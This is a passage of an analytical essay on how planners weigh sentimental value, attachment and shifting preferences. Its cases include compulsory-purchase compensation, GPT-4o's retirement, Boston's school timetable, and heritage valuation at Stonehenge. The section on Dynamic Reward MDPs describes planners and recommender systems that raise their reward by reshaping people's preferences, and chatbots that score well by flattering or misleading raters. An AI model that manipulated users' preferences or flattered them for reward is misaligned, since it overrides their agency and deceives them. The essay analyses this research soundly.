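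Another objection, that keepsakes are only a means to comfort or happy memories, matters more for a planner, because if it is right, the planner could replace them with anything that produced more comfort. Fletcher doubts that any argument can conclusively refute this, but he offers two tests. First, people refuse to swap a keepsake for a slightly more efficient source of the same pleasure, and this seems reasonable. Second, if they give one up for a much larger good, they can reasonably regret the loss, which would be odd if they had only exchanged less of something for more of it. He adds that some keepsakes are painful. A widow may be right to keep her husband's letters even if she knows she would be less unhappy without them, but a planner that maximised her reported mood would throw them away.

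In *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025), Gaïa Vu Ngoc allows that keepsakes are useful in a broader sense, since they can remind people who they are and what matters to them. She cites a study that asked people which three items they would save from a burning house. About a third of the answers were sentimental items such as photographs and heirlooms.

### Whether people can be mistaken

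Fletcher thinks people can go wrong about sentimental value in several ways. A man who is attached to a book because a friend once read it has chosen the wrong object if the friend was indifferent to the book and the two never discussed it. A woman who stays in a much-loved house that she can't afford is attached to the right object but gives it too much weight. A parent who thinks a child's painting is great art has confused sentimental value with artistic value. Fletcher's definition also implies that people can be wrong about the facts. If a jeweller secretly swapped a grandfather's ring for a copy, the copy would lack the history that its owner treasures.

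Vu Ngoc is less willing to correct people about what has sentimental value. She considers Levi Tenen's view that the reason to value a keepsake for its own sake comes from warranted love or admiration for the person connected with it. She imagines Jeanne, who loves someone too much, or loves someone morally reprehensible. On Tenen's view Jeanne's keepsakes have no sentimental value, however much they matter to her, and Vu Ngoc finds this hard to accept. Tenen's view also leaves out holiday souvenirs that have no connection with a loved person. Other attachments form only in retrospect, as when someone becomes sentimental about a neighbourhood or a daily routine that meant little at the time, so a survey of present attachments can't include those that haven't formed yet.

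A planner can use records to correct factual errors about which ring is which. It has no comparable evidence about whether Jeanne's love is warranted, and a public authority that judged citizens' relationships would be intrusive even if its judgments were accurate.

### Where heirlooms meet heritage

Philosophers contrast personal value, such as that of Cohen's eraser, with impersonal value, which exists for everyone. In *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*, Matthes (2015) uses his grandfather's ring as the standard example of personal value and Niagara Falls as that of impersonal value. Philosophers disagree about heritage, with universalists saying that everyone has reason to value any group's heritage and particularists saying that only the group does.

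Matthes rejects two accounts of what "for everyone" means. Thomas Nagel ties impersonal value to what people can recognise after setting aside their own points of view. That suits the relief of suffering, which everyone ought to care about, but a person indifferent to Niagara Falls has not failed in a duty. Joseph Raz's work suggests a weaker requirement, that everyone must at least respect the thing, for instance by not destroying it. Matthes accepts this requirement but points out that it also covers his grandfather's ring, as long as he values the ring for good reasons. He concludes that a thing has impersonal value when everyone has some reason to value it, even if the reason is not compelling and differs from person to person, which makes scope a matter of degree. Descendants, neighbours and archaeologists, for example, may have different reasons to value the same ruin.

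Sentimental value can also belong to groups. Matthes describes a softball team that always goes to the same bar after games. Years after the bar has closed, the players still point out where "our bar" used to be. Fletcher distinguishes the value of war memorials and public monuments from sentimental value, but puts both in a wider class of things that are valuable for their own sake because of their history. Matthes doubts that the distinction is so clear, and prefers to sort cases by who has reason to value the thing.

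People can have reason to value heritage without being descended from those who made or owned it. Matthes would have reason to value the ring if he were adopted, or if its owner had been a close friend. Living near a site, studying it or sharing a citizenship with its builders can also supply a reason, so he thinks most significant heritage is valuable to people well beyond the group that claims it. The number of people with a reason to value it also tends to grow as it ages. He cites an estimate that the most recent common ancestor of everyone now alive lived between 2,000 and 5,000 years ago.

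The fact that people in many places have reason to value an object doesn't settle who should hold it. Yale University agreed to return Incan artefacts from Machu Picchu to Peru, where it runs a study centre jointly with a university in Cusco. Matthes supports the arrangement because the local setting helps people appreciate the objects, even though people elsewhere also have reason to value them.

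A planner that sorts everything into listed heritage and private property has no category for the softball team's attachment to its bar. No heritage register includes the bar, and its market price doesn't reflect how much the players would miss it. The planner would need to record who has reason to value each thing and what their reasons are.

### Welfare, claims and market price

Suppose a council's planner has two possible sites for a clinic, and one contains a widow's cottage with a market value of £200,000. She raised her children there and would accept no less than £260,000, so her attachment is worth £60,000 to her. The planner can ignore that £60,000, count it as part of her welfare, or treat it as the basis of a claim she holds against the council. The table compares the results when the cottage site saves £40,000 or £80,000 over the other site, after the council has paid the market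 price for the cottage.

| Treatment of the £60,000 | Site saves £40,000 | Site saves £80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond market price | Take the cottage, pay £200,000 | Take the cottage, pay £200,000 |
| Part of her welfare | Use the other site | Take the cottage, whatever she receives |
| A claim against the council | Use the other site | Take the cottage only if she receives £260,000 |

Outsiders can check a market price, and the widow can't raise it by exaggerating. But if the council uses market price alone, it imposes a £60,000 loss to save £40,000. The welfare treatment avoids this, and it counts Jeanne's losses whether or not she loves the right person. It also justifies taking the cottage and leaving the widow £60,000 worse off if the small benefits to other people add up to a large enough total.

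Treating her attachment as a claim prevents that. In the last case, the council can pay her in full and still be £20,000 ahead. But if the claim includes a right to refuse, she can hold out for almost all of the £80,000 or block the clinic.

The respect that Matthes describes supports a more modest claim. Fletcher reaches a similar position in response to the worry that sentimental value would make morality too demanding by requiring people to look after one another's keepsakes. He answers that others should not destroy or damage such things but may have no duty to pay for their upkeep. So a planner running a public storage facility should not throw out a family's letters to gain a little space, but it need not build a bigger facility to hold them.

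The planner can combine the welfare and claim treatments. It can use the widow's full loss to choose the site, and her claim to decide what the council owes her if it takes the cottage.

### Compensation for losing a home

English law on compulsory purchase starts from market price. The *Land Compensation Act 1961* values land at what a willing seller could expect on the open market, with no allowance for the sale being compulsory. The government's guide for residents, *Compulsory purchase and compensation*, describes the aim of compensation as leaving people neither better nor worse off financially. Where a building such as a place of worship has no market, compensation may equal the cost of providing the facility elsewhere, the measure Kay objected to for Stewkley church.

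Two years after the Roskill Commission suggested paying families extra for having to leave against their will, Parliament created such a payment in the *Land Compensation Act 1973*. The guide explains that this home loss payment recognises the distress and discomfort of a forced move. Under a formula Parliament adopted in 1991, an owner-occupier receives 10 per cent of the home's market value, subject to a minimum and a maximum. *The Home Loss Payments (Prescribed Amounts) (England) Regulations 2023* set these at £8,100 and £81,000 from 1 October 2023, and a copy of the guide printed in June 2026 gives the same figures. Tenants receive a flat £8,100. Both owners and tenants must have lived in the home as their main residence for at least a year.

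The widow would receive £20,000 on top of her £200,000, plus her moving costs. That is £40,000 less than she would have accepted.

| Resident | Market value of home | Home loss payment |
|---|---|---|
| Owner for 40 years | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| Owner for 14 months | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| Owner for 14 months | £600,000 | £60,000 |
| Owner for 40 years | £1,200,000 | £81,000 |
| Tenant for 40 years | £200,000 | £8,100 |
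| Owner for 11 months | £200,000 | Nothing |

Length of residence doesn't affect the payment beyond the one-year threshold. A couple who own a home together share one payment, so the total is no larger for two people's attachments than for one person's. The department raises the limits in line with house prices, which have no clear connection with how much people mind leaving. *Compulsory purchase reform*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that since 18 February 2026 people who have failed to comply with certain enforcement notices no longer qualify. These people may be just as attached to their homes as their neighbours.

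The formula lets officials calculate the payment quickly, and people neither have to prove their grief nor gain by exaggerating it. It works much less well as a planner's estimate of attachment. Suppose one road route would demolish 20 owner-occupied homes worth £150,000 each, and another would demolish 20 worth £400,000 each. Home loss payments raise the cost of the homes from £3 million to £3.3 million on the first route and from £8 million to £8.8 million on the second. The gap widens from £5 million to £5.5 million, which strengthens the case for demolishing the cheaper homes, even if the people in them are more attached to where they live.

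### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind with GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface.

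According to OpenAI, the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back said they preferred its conversational style and warmth, and wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. In February 2026, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, linked #keep4o, the online campaign to keep the model, with worries about accessibility.

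Much of this loss was not sentimental in Fletcher's sense. A newer model can be just as warm, and OpenAI said that it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth. The need for more time reflects the difficulty of switching, which longer notice reduces. But someone who had talked to GPT-4o every night through a bereavement might value that model for its part in the experience and not accept an equally warm replacement. Fletcher's definition could cover this case, because it includes things people used during a significant experience. OpenAI's announcement does not distinguish such users from those who only liked the style.

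OpenAI gave two main reasons for the retirement: the improvements were in place, and most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, with 0.1 per cent of users still picking GPT-4o on any given day. It said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use, but gave no figure for computing or maintenance costs. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* suggested its own explanation, that each extra model adds support, evaluation and safety-monitoring work and that retiring one can free computing capacity. OpenAI came closer to giving a resource reason in May 2026, when its *Model Release Notes* said it was retiring two other little-used models so that it could "better serve" newer ones. It gave users of those models 30 and 90 days' notice.

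The 0.1 per cent figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure is a share of all users or only of paying ones. If it is a share of all users, and one in twenty of them pays, then 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o used it on a given day. A daily figure also misses some of the people who use a model once a week for something that matters to them.

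Even a perfect count would not show how much these people cared. Out of a million daily users, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 people. Suppose retiring the model gives each of the other 999,000 a service improvement worth one penny, or £9,990 in total. Retirement does more good than harm if each of the 1,000 loses something worth £2 (£2,000 in total), but more harm than good if each loses something worth £20 (£20,000 in total). The usage share is 0.1 per cent in both cases, and at that share retirement lowers total welfare only if the average loss is more than 999 times the average gain.

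What people will give up to keep a thing is better evidence of how much they care. If keeping GPT-4o for those million users cost £5,000, OpenAI could have asked the 1,000 to pay £5 each. Their answers would have separated mild preference from strong attachment, at least among those who could afford it. This would also fit Fletcher's view of upkeep, since only the people attached to the model would pay to maintain it.

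## Preferences and expectations that form around what exists

Some of GPT-4o's users had built their working habits around it, so moving to another model took effort even if the new one was just as good. The same is true of most lasting arrangements, because people take jobs, book childcare and choose homes expecting things to stay roughly as they are. A planner that compares only the finished arrangements leaves out the effort and disruption of moving from one to the other. People also grow fond of what they have, and would often have grown fond of the alternative, so their approval afterwards can be a poor guide to what the planner should have chosen.

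### The Boston school timetable

Each of Boston's school buses serves several schools, so the schools open at staggered times, and changing one school's start time can change the bus routes of many others. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports, in the first part of an essay for The Regulatory Review, that the city last restructured these times in 1990 and that busing nearly 30,000 pupils cost $120 million in 2016. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the school district's 2017 competition for software to plan the routes and start times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin write in *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes* that choosing times for a whole district is difficult because it involves estimating the effect on transport costs and reconciling several other objectives.

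The district wanted teenagers to start school later so they could sleep more, and younger children to get home before dark. It also wanted lower busing costs, suitable times for pupils with special needs, and a fairer spread of the popular start times among racial groups. Goodman notes that officials considered another goal, "minimizing overall change in the system", but gave priority to the others. A plan could therefore change nearly every school's start time without lowering its score.

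The resulting plan gave 84 per cent of the city's 125 schools new start times. The first two rows below come from *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and the rest from a report by the broadcaster GBH (2017).

| | Existing times | Planned times |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | Over 94% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
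| White elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | Just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | Just under half |

The plan made early starts equally common in each group of young children by making them more common in every group. In the district's survey, parents and staff had preferred a start between 8 and 8.30. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. One elementary school's day would have ended at 1.55 p.m. instead of 4.10, and a father there expected to pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage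 jobs with inflexible hours.

Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The superintendent shelved the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after the school committee approved it. In a letter quoted by GBH (2017), he wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The city kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million more by dropping the new times, according to the second part of Goodman's essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

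### Costs of changing and costs that last

The families' complaints mixed two sorts of loss. Having to rearrange a work shift, or the hours of a nurse who travels to school with a disabled child, is a one-time loss caused by the change. Paying for two more hours of childcare every afternoon is a lasting loss. One way to separate them is to imagine a family that had always lived with the new timetable. It would have nothing to rearrange, but it would still have to pay someone to look after a five-year-old from 1.55 until the end of the working day. Some lasting losses shrink with time, since parents who know school will finish early can look for a job with different hours.

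Whether a plan is worthwhile can depend on whether its costs are one-off or recurring. In a hypothetical example, a new timetable saves a district $15 million a year, and 20,000 families each say it would cost them $1,000. If they mean the one-off cost of rearranging their lives, the savings cover the total of $20 million in 16 months. If they mean $100 a month for extra childcare over a ten-month school year, they lose $20 million every year, which is more than the district saves. Asking families only what the change would cost doesn't distinguish these cases. A survey would need separate questions about the first year and, say, the fifth.

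WBUR quotes a mother of three who thought parents were upset about the disruption and would find that things fell into place. She may have been right that families would adjust their routines, but the childcare bills would have remained. A planner that dismissed every complaint as resistance to change would have missed those bills. But treating every complaint as permanent would have meant keeping the 1990 timetable indefinitely.

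Designers can add the amount of change to the objective. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests language-model agents that help people plan school timetables, and the figures an agent reports include the average change from the original times. In one exchange, the agent offers a compromise with an average change of 11.5 minutes. An average can hide large changes, and this one would be the same if nine schools in ten kept their times and the tenth moved by nearly two hours. Michelle Wu, then president of Boston's city council, proposed limiting each school's change to an hour from one year to the next. That would help families who can absorb a small shift but not a big one. But if a two-hour change were spread over two years, families who need a new childminder after any change would have to find one twice.

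Reliance also raises a question of fairness. An expectation is legitimate when people had good grounds for relying on it, such as a promise from the authority or a long practice that the authority let them plan around. Most Boston families had only the long practice, but parents at one school, which teaches disabled and non-disabled children together, had stronger grounds. According to WBUR, the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, yet this school's opening moved from 8.30 to 7.15. GPT-4o's users had similar grounds to complain about the short notice they got after OpenAI's promise.

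A legitimate expectation usually supports a claim to notice, gradual change or compensation, but seldom to permanent protection from change. Wealthier and whiter schools in Boston had tended to get the better start times, and a right to keep them forever would have made that inequality permanent. Goodman asks whether fairness requires spreading good start times equally or spreading disruption equally. The NAACP's objection suggests that even equal disruption would be unfair if measured in minutes, because an hour's shift is harder on a parent who can't change her working hours. Goodman thinks a rerun with more weight on stability might have won more support, though with less equity.

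Transition costs also depend on when a change comes. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, two of the Boston team, later worked with Zhen Lian on San Francisco's timetable. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the city changed the times of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. The pandemic had already broken most families' routines, and Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, that online learning let the district start with "a clean slate". But the process also differed from Boston's. Officials could explore thousands of possible timetables and see how much each would disrupt existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). It is therefore unclear how much the timing alone contributed to San Francisco's success.

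A year later, a majority of the elementary-school parents and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes. In *Surprise?*, a student project on the survey, Patel (2023) puts average satisfaction at 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents whose school had their first-choice time averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73, and those with their third choice 1.84. So people had not simply come to like whatever they got. But because the survey took place after the change, it can't show how many parents had re-ranked the times after living with the new ones.

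### Whether later approval justifies a choice

Officials often cite approval of this kind to defend a plan. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when it is a good defence. In her first example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She predicts that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems good, but a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Harman thinks the girl would be right about her future feelings but should still wait until she is older.

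The reasoning seems to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because the goal of belief is always truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change. Once the child exists, her mother loves her, and that love makes it reasonable to prefer the past in which she was born, even if waiting would have been better overall. Before conception there is no child to love, so the mother doesn't yet have that reason.

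The girl could also predict that if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so the same argument supports both conceiving now and waiting. A planner can't reliably settle the matter by forecasting which choice people would be *more* glad about, because they can be gladder about the worse one. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. Mary knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, and also that she would love the child intensely. If she has no more children, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence.

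Harman treats later approval as evidence, though other facts can defeat it. It loses its force if the approval would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, if it would come from love or attachment, or if people would approve only because they could no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been. None of these applies in the film example, where the person will be glad to have worked because working was the better choice.

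Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, explains why attachment has this effect. To regret something in his "all-in" sense is to prefer that it had gone otherwise, and to affirm it is to prefer that it went as it did, so nobody can do both at once. Affirming something you are attached to also commits you to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic". A young mother who loves her child can't regret her decision to conceive in this sense, but this does not justify the decision afterwards.

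Wallace thinks our attachments may commit us to affirming even past atrocities, because for all we know, the people and projects we love depend on them. He calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism. Even readers who find it too bleak can accept that if loving what exists would commit people to affirming almost any history that led to it, their affirmation is very weak evidence that the history was right.

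In 1887, as work on the Eiffel Tower began, a group of French artists and writers published a protest against it. The tower had a permit for only twenty years, but it stayed up and became one of the best-loved structures in the world. People may have come to love it because they found the finished tower better than the drawings, which would be evidence that the protesters misjudged it. Or they may have become attached to it because they grew up with it, as they might have with whatever else stood there. Reactions from adults seeing the tower for the first time would help to distinguish these explanations, although its fame affects those reactions too.

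Even affection that came only from familiarity mattered by 1909, when the permit was due to run out. By then there were people whom demolition would have hurt. Wallace, in *Replies*, holds that valuing something involves being disposed to sadness or distress if it is damaged or destroyed. So attachment could be a good reason to keep the tower in 1909 without having been a reason to build it in 1887. (The army's use of it for radio was another reason to keep it.)

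The same answer applies to demolition and to keeping a bad arrangement. If a council clears a market hall and builds flats, the people who later raise children there may be unable to wish that it had kept the hall. Their feelings count against demolishing the flats, but they don't show that the council was right to clear the site. If the council instead keeps a hall it should have replaced, and a new generation of traders comes to love it, their attachment is a reason to spare the hall now, but it doesn't make the earlier decision a good one. If a planner learns from past decisions and its designers label each one by how people felt twenty years later, demolitions and preservations will both tend to look like successes.

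### Planning when actions change preferences

AI researchers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that MDPs assume preferences never change. It proposes a Dynamic Reward MDP, which adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate things. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world.

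The planner then needs a rule for which of a person's preferences to use, since they can change during the plan. Let r(t, θ) be the score that a person with preferences θ gives to what happens at step t of a plan with h steps. The planner can add up r(t, θ₀), which judges every step by the person's initial preferences, r(t, θₕ), which judges every step by their final ones, or r(t, θₜ), which judges each step by the preferences they have at that step.

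Suppose a town can keep its market hall or replace it with a glass pavilion. Residents currently value the hall at 6 points a year and the pavilion at 2. If the town builds the pavilion, their tastes will change after three years, and from then on they would value the pavilion at 9 and the hall at 3. If the town keeps the hall, their tastes will stay the same.

| Tastes used to judge each year | Hall, 5 years | Pavilion, 5 years | Hall, 10 years | Pavilion, 10 years |
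|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Final | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| Momentary | 30 | 24 | 60 | 69 |

Judged by initial tastes, the hall scores higher over both five and ten years, while the pavilion does if judged by final tastes. Under momentary tastes, the hall scores higher over five years, but the pavilion pulls ahead after seven and still leads at ten. The pavilion scores 69 points over ten years, but would score only 20 without the change in taste.

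The planner could raise its score further by speeding up the change. Suppose a publicity campaign costs the equivalent of 5 points and makes people's tastes change after one year instead of three. After subtracting the campaign's cost, the pavilion scores 78 by momentary tastes over ten years. Over five years it scores 33, which beats the hall's 30. The planner would now demolish the hall even over the shorter period, and would run the campaign only because it raises the pavilion's score. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who can have either of two sets of preferences, when the change between them is irreversible. If the average reward people can get after the change is higher than the best they could get without it, a planner that uses momentary preferences will bring the change about, provided it looks far enough ahead.

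Systems that people already use have similar incentives. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are in effect using momentary preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100, so over more than two steps the system does best by converting him. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to using final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well by flattering or misleading them.

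Relying on initial preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it looks safer. A planner installed after the pavilion had changed people's tastes would start from those tastes and keep the pavilion. If some people later came to prefer a hall, the planner would still use the old scores and might even try to change these people back. A planner that uses initial preferences can also push people away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition makes him one, although he will hate the life once he has it.

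Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and under most of the other five the planner would keep the hall. One is to judge each year by the tastes people would have had if the planner had done nothing. Another is to use momentary tastes but rule out any plan that alters how tastes would otherwise have developed. A third is to look only one step ahead. A fourth is to allow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences people could come to have, which rules out the pavilion because it is worse by present tastes. The last is to pick one set of preferences as the right one, which a person has to do.

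Giving every set of preferences a veto is attractive because no one's present or future self ends up worse off than if the planner had done nothing. But the rule also makes whatever people have adapted to hard to remove. If the pavilion had been there first, and people's tastes had formed around it, the same rule would have protected the pavilion. Designers ought to avoid such arbitrary protection. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may often permit only inaction, and conclude that designers will have to choose between such caution and difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

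Planners can't make those judgements from the mathematics alone, because the numbers in the town example would be the same whether the campaign consisted of honest public lectures on modern architecture or lies about the hall's foundations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that satisfied preferences alone don't show whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from a single user to a whole population, whose values can drift or change between generations.

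*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate preference changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing why the preference changed. A later answer deserves more weight if people changed their minds after thinking the question through, but the earlier answer may be the better guide if they gave the later one with less thought. Harman's defeaters also depend on why people approve.

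When comparing options, a planner could apply this by giving itself no credit for changes in taste it expects its own plan to cause. The pavilion would then score 20 over ten years against the hall's 60, and the town would keep the hall. If the town built the pavilion anyway and people grew attached to it, the planner would use their new tastes in any later decision about bringing back the hall. This rule would be too strict if people came to like the pavilion because they learned something about it. In that case, the council could put up a temporary pavilion for a summer and ask people again before demolishing anything.

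## Putting a price on heritage with surveys

A planner comparing an old market hall with the flats that could replace it can look up what flats sell for, but the hall's history has no market price. Economists try to estimate one by asking people what they would pay to preserve such places. Nearly three-quarters of the measured benefits of a road tunnel at Stonehenge came from one such survey.

### The parts of total economic value

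Economists divide the total economic value of a place into use value, option value and non-use value. DCMS's *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage* (2026), a study for Britain's culture ministry, splits non-use value into existence, altruistic and bequest value. A cathedral has altruistic value because other people can enjoy it now, and bequest value because it can be passed on to later generations.

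Adding these parts together can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a visitor would pay £10 to see the cathedral, and her brother would pay £3 so that she can. If he specifically wants her to see it, his £3 is a further benefit. If he only wants her to be better off, he should also mind the tax she pays for its upkeep. An analyst who counts his pleasure at her visit but not his displeasure at her tax bill will overstate the total.

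The American economist John Krutilla made the classic case for counting existence value in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), which dealt with scenic wonders and fragile ecosystems. The owner of a canyon can charge people who visit it, but not people who are simply glad it exists. Krutilla thought there were many such people, including some who would hate to visit the wilderness they wanted to save. Their donations to conservation groups were some evidence that they valued it. If a mining company offers the owner more than visitors will pay, the owner will sell, even if the canyon is worth more to the public than the ore.

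Krutilla also argued that a canyon should become more valuable over time relative to whatever a dam or a mine there would supply, because technology keeps finding new ways to produce power and raw materials but cannot produce another canyon. A comparison at today's prices therefore understates the case for keeping it. Both arguments apply to heritage, since builders can always put up more flats but not another Norman church. Neither argument shows how large existence value is in a given case, and existence value is zero for anything nobody has heard of.

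### From a question to a total

Contingent valuation tries to measure these values with a survey. Suppose a council wants to know what repairing its market hall is worth to a town of 50,000 households. The survey first presents a scenario in which the hall will stay open for thirty years if it is repaired, but otherwise will close next year and the council will clear the site. A vaguer scenario, such as "protecting the hall", would leave each respondent to imagine a different project.

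The survey then names a payment vehicle, the way people would pay, such as a one-off rise in council tax. The Art Newspaper (1999) explains that asking people about payment reveals more than asking generally whether they like old buildings, because it makes them consider that they would be giving up some of a limited income.

Each respondent then gets a bid, a single sum to accept or refuse. The analyst varies the sum at random between respondents and fits a curve to the answers. In the usual logit model, the probability that a household accepts a bid of b pounds is

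P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − βb)).

Here α reflects how much an average household wants the repairs, and β reflects how much it minds losing each pound. A household accepts if it wants the repairs more than it minds losing the full amount asked, after allowing for random differences between households. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.06, the model predicts these answers.

| Tax rise (b) | α − βb | Share accepting |
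|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| £10 | 0.6 | 65% |
| £20 | 0 | 50% |
| £40 | −1.2 | 23% |
| £80 | −3.6 | 3% |

Median willingness to pay is the bid that half of households would accept. A household accepts a bid b with probability one half when α − βb is zero, so the median is α/β, or £20. Multiplying this by 50,000 households gives £1 million.

The median shows what would win a vote, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the mean, because some households would pay far more than £20. Assuming nobody's value is below zero, the mean in this model is ln(1 + e^α)/β, which comes to £24.39 a household, or about £1.22 million for the town. Repairs costing £1.1 million, or £22 a household, would therefore pass the cost-benefit test even though most households would vote against paying that much.

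The result also depends on the assumption that no household values the repairs below zero. According to the model, 23 per cent of households would refuse the repairs even if they were free, presumably because they want the site for something else. If the analyst lets these households have negative values, the mean falls to £20, the same as the median, and the repairs fail on both. A planner given only the £1.22 million figure could not tell that the analyst had set the opponents' losses to zero.

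### The tunnel at Stonehenge

The A303, a main road to the south-west of England, runs close to Stonehenge and is badly congested in summer. In 2014 the government committed to a tunnel that would take most of the road out of this part of the World Heritage Site. The National Audit Office's *Improving the A303 between Amesbury and Berwick Down* (2019) reports that the tunnel would return only 31p of benefit for every pound spent under the standard method for appraising transport schemes. Highways England, the agency responsible, therefore added a monetary value for heritage to the appraisal.

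There was a good reason to add the heritage benefit, although adding a benefit after a scheme has failed the usual test looks suspicious. Planners chose a tunnel, which costs much more than a wider surface road, largely to protect the site. The standard calculation included the cost of that protection but left out its benefit.

The survey covered 3,535 people in three samples: visitors to Stonehenge, users of the A303 and the general public. People who favoured moving the road stated what they would pay for it in taxes, and people who opposed the scheme stated what compensation they would need. A blog post, *the heritage value of stonehenge tunnel* (2017), reprints extracts from the researchers' report, released through a freedom-of-information request. To avoid double counting effects covered elsewhere in the business case, the researchers valued only the heritage effects of removing the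 road, which they listed as less noise, more tranquillity, better views and a less divided landscape. Subtracting the opponents' compensation from the supporters' payments gave a net benefit of £1.3 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of £1.1 billion to £1.4 billion. The researchers could not separate use value from non-use value.

Highways England's appraisal included £955 million for heritage, in 2010 prices and with later benefits discounted. This made up 73 per cent of the scheme's monetised benefits and raised the return to £1.15 for every pound spent. The Department for Transport still considered that low value for money, and the National Audit Office called benefits calculated in this way "inherently uncertain". Opponents of the scheme put the return without heritage at £0.29, close to the National Audit Office's figure of £0.31.

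The auditor's figures imply costs of about £1,138 million and other benefits of about £353 million. Heritage therefore had to be worth at least £785 million for the scheme to break even, which is 18 per cent less than the £955 million estimate. Scaling that estimate down to match the bottom of the confidence interval gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.02, so the scheme still just passes. But the interval allows only for the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone, not for errors or omissions in the information respondents were given.

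The transport economist Goodwin makes this objection in *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin*. He points out that the answers depend on the information respondents get, and that these respondents knew the scheme mainly as something its promoters said would protect the site. The survey did tell them that the scheme would have adverse effects on other monuments, so their answers could take some harm into account. Some opponents therefore went too far when they said that the survey had priced the removal of the old road and ignored the damage from the new one. But the survey's warning was general. It did not describe what the tunnel's entrances and approach roads would do to particular places, and the planning examiners had not yet assessed that harm.

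The examiners reported in January 2020 and advised the government to refuse consent because the harm to the site would be permanent. They found that the scheme would physically alter the landscape more than anything had in its 6,000 years "as a place of widely acknowledged human significance", according to a passage quoted in *The A303 Stonehenge Examiners recommended refusal. Why?*, a page by the Stonehenge Alliance, which campaigned against the road. If survey respondents had read that finding and lowered the national total by £171 million, or about £6 per British household, the scheme would no longer have broken even. Nobody repeated the survey with the finding included, so it is unknown whether respondents would have lowered the total that much.

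The examiners and the survey also measured different things. The survey measured a net change, in which quiet around the stones could make up for a cutting elsewhere. ICOMOS-UK, the British branch of the body that advises UNESCO on monuments, rejects that kind of exchange in *A303 route in and near the Stonehenge WHS*, arguing that benefits in one part of a World Heritage Site cannot mitigate harm to another. It did not oppose tunnelling, but it thought this tunnel too short. The survey could not help decide how long the tunnel should be, because a short tunnel and a long one would both remove the road from beside the stones, and the government had rejected longer tunnels as unaffordable.

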